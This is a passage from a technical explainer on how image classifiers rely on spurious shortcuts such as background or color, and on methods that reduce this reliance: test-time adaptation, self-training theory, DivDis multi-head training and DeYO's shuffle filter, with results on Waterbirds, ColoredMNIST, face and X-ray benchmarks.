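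The results on Waterbirds are better, perhaps because the training set includes some mismatched birds. Before adaptation, the network correctly classifies about 71 percent of images even in the worst group. If T3A assigns most target images to the right class, each class prototype averages similar birds on both backgrounds, and the background partly cancels out. On ColoredMNIST, most assignments are wrong, and T3A slightly increased the error.

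Zhao and colleagues found that only T3A and test-time training consistently improved the worst group. TENT and SHOT did so only with TTAB's impractical tuning on true test labels, and the table reflects that tuning. Re-estimating the statistics also lost 9 points, which TENT had to make up.

### When self-training drops the shortcut

Chen and colleagues proved that self-training can remove a shortcut completely under certain conditions. They study a linear classifier with two kinds of input, the true signal $x_1$ and the shortcut $x_2$, and train it on unlabeled target data with a loss that behaves much like entropy:

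$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-|w_1 \cdot x_1 + w_2 \cdot x_2|}\big]$$

After each step, the method rescales the weights to length 1. The loss doesn't explicitly penalize the shortcut, but the bird example shows how the shortcut's weight can still fall. With a weight of 3 on shape and 1 on background, a waterbird scores 4 on water and 2 on land. The losses are 0.018 and 0.135, which average 0.077. Dropping the background would give the bird a score of 3 in both places and lower the loss to 0.050. With the weights reversed, the average loss is again 0.077, but dropping the background would leave a score of 1 and raise the loss to 0.37, so training keeps the shortcut.

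The proof makes three assumptions:

- *An uninformative shortcut.* In the target, the shortcut is independent of both the label and the true signal, and it follows a bell curve.
- *Clear clusters.* The true signal falls into well-separated clusters, each with a single peak and no sharp edges.
- *A decent start.* The source classifier is already fairly confident on the target, gives substantial weight to the true signal, and lets the shortcut move its scores only a little.

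The second assumption rules out a case where the third is not enough. If the model is already certain and correct about most photos but undecided about a few, the photos it is certain about have almost no influence on training. The few it is undecided about then increase the weight on the shortcut, even though the average loss started low.

When the assumptions hold, the shortcut's weight shrinks quickly toward zero. The number of unlabeled examples needed grows with the inverse fourth power of the leftover weight permitted, so halving that weight takes about 16 times as many. The theorem guarantees that the shortcut disappears, but not that the final classifier is accurate. For the simpler case where the signal is a single number that follows a bell curve within each class, Chen and colleagues proved that training reaches the best possible linear classifier.

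Experiments with small neural networks tested the idea. In the first, the network classified celebrity photos as men or women. In the source photos, all of the men and none of the women were blond, while the 57,000 unlabeled target photos had the ordinary mix of hair colors. The other experiments used digits whose color was linked to the class in the source but random in the target.

| Target accuracy (%) | Source-only | After self-training |
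|---|---|---|
| Faces, hair color as shortcut | 81 | 88 |
| Ten digits, color linked to class in 95% of images | 82 | 91 |
| Ten digits, color linked to class in 97% of images | 72 | 67 |
| Two groups of digits | 94 | 96 |

Most of the faces that self-training corrected were blond women and non-blond men, so the network seems to have relied less on hair color. In the middle two rows, strengthening the link in the source by 2 points turned a 9-point gain into a 5-point loss. The network that got worse had scored 98 percent on source test images, so its source accuracy did not reveal the problem.

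These digits are also an easier case than those in TTAB. Their colors are random, so they push predictions in both directions and the effect averages out. In TTAB, the color consistently indicated the wrong class and the starting model was wrong most of the time, which violates the first and third assumptions.

### Learning both rules, then choosing

DivDis, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, avoids betting on whichever rule the network learned first. It trains one network with two or more heads, which share the same features but make separate predictions. Each head $f_i$ has to fit the source labels, and the heads have to give unrelated answers on unlabeled target images:

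$$\sum_i L_{\text{source}}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i, \hat y_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The middle term is the *mutual information* between two heads' target predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$, which measures how much knowing one head's prediction helps predict the other's. Rewarding disagreement instead would not work, because a head could reverse all of the first head's predictions on target images while using the same feature. Two heads that always agree and two that always disagree both have a mutual information of 0.69, the maximum for two equally common classes. On the 100 target photos above, a bird head and a background head agree on exactly half, and their mutual information is zero. The last term keeps each head's mix of predictions close to an expected class mix $p(y)$, so that no head gives every target image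 the same label.

The developer then labels the target images (16 by default) on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues tested this on data in which the shortcut matched the label in every source example. They compared it with methods including Group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Guessing | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
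|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background as shortcut | 50.0 | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| Open or closed mouth, lipstick as shortcut | 50.0 | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| Relation between two sentences, negation as shortcut | 33.3 | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

This is not a fair test of Group DRO, because the source data had no mismatched examples for it to upweight. A more useful control trained two networks separately and used target labels to choose between them. It reached only 36.0 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, so choosing with target labels can't explain the result by itself. The two networks weren't trained to differ on the target images, and they learned much the same rule.

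The advantage is smaller when the source contains some mismatched examples, because their labels already contradict the pure shortcut and leave the heads less freedom to differ. On the ordinary Waterbirds data, DivDis scored 85.6 percent in the worst group, and JTT, which gives extra weight to training examples that a first model got wrong, scored 86.7. On faces, DivDis scored 55.0 and JTT scored 81.1. These results used settings chosen by worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing each example's group. With settings chosen by average accuracy instead, DivDis led 81.0 to 62.5 on birds and 55.0 to 40.6 on faces.

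DivDis can also fail to find the right rule. In one test, each image combined four pictures, any of which predicted the label in the source data. With four heads, the best accuracy was 99.4 percent for the handwritten digit but only 53.4 percent for the CIFAR photograph, which is close to guessing. A model trained to use that photograph reached 68.7 percent. More labels would not close this gap, because they can only select among rules the heads have already learned.

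Results on medical images were more modest. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors insert to treat it, so a detector can learn to look for the drain. Detection matters most for patients who don't have a drain yet. For them, DivDis raised the AUC (the chance that a sick patient gets a higher score than a healthy one) from 0.717 to 0.737, and pseudo-labeling raised it to 0.721. DivDis also benefited from an unlabeled sample with equal numbers of X-rays with and without drains, and drawing such a sample requires knowing who has a drain.

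DivDis reached 90.4 percent accuracy on the WILDS tumor slides, compared with 86.7 percent for Noisy Student and 91.4 percent for SwAV, which Lee and colleagues left out of their table. The comparison is only approximate because they used unlabeled slides from the benchmark's validation set instead of its test set.

### Adapting several copies during use

Shamsi and colleagues bring a similar idea to test-time adaptation, where there are no labels to choose with. They keep $K$ copies of the network's normalization parameters $\theta_i$, adapt each with different settings, and average the predictions. The loss is

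$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell(X;\theta_i) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K)$$

where $\ell$ is the entropy loss on the incoming batch $X$ and $\Omega$ penalizes copies for being too alike. In the most successful version, it discourages the copies from being sensitive to the same changes in the image.

| Average target accuracy (%) | ColoredMNIST | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| TENT | 56.3 | 81.9 |
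| SAR | 57.3 | 83.2 |
| DeYO | 76.9 | 86.5 |
| Several copies, no penalty | 79.2 | 87.9 |
| Several copies, best penalty | 81.3 | 89.2 |

These scores are averages, so they could hide a weak group, and they are not comparable with the TTAB results. The table also has no unadapted model, so we cannot tell how much adaptation helped overall.

The biggest improvement on ColoredMNIST, about 20 points, comes from going from SAR to DeYO, before any extra copies are added. Both methods skip unreliable images, but DeYO adds a second check. It cuts each image into patches, shuffles them, and learns from the image only if shuffling lowers the probability of the predicted class by more than 30 points. Shuffling destroys the shape of a digit or a bird but leaves most of the color and background, so the check favors images that the model recognized by shape. The multi-copy method uses the same check.

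The filter supplies information that the unlabeled images lack, which is that the model should rely on shape rather than color. On a task that depends on texture, the filter could favor the wrong feature. The extra copies add 2 to 5 points, but averaging them doesn't identify the right rule either, because the average will rely on the background if most of the copies do.

### How many labels does it take?

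Chen and colleagues' self-training and DeYO's filter need no target labels, but users can't confirm without labels that the assumptions hold. DivDis needs some labels from the start, and the number can be very small. Lee and colleagues proved that, to pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to label

$$m = \frac{2\,(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

randomly chosen target images, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. If the bird head is always right and the background head is right half the time, 36 labels guarantee the correct choice with 95 percent probability. This is a cautious figure. One mismatched bird is enough to decide between these two heads, and five random photos will include at least one with 97 percent probability.

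Labeling the images on which the heads disagree most further reduces the number of labels needed. In a test on images pairing a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, one label chosen this way was enough, while random selection took up to 32. On the fully matched Waterbirds and face data, DivDis with four target labels did better than two methods that trained directly on 128 target labels.

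Choosing between the heads sometimes requires no target labels. Lee and colleagues plotted which part of a source image each head relied on, and found that one head used the digit and the other the vehicle. Anyone who knows that the vehicle matters can choose the right head from one such plot. This is harder when the shortcut and the true signal occupy the same pixels, as the stain and the cells do on a tissue slide.
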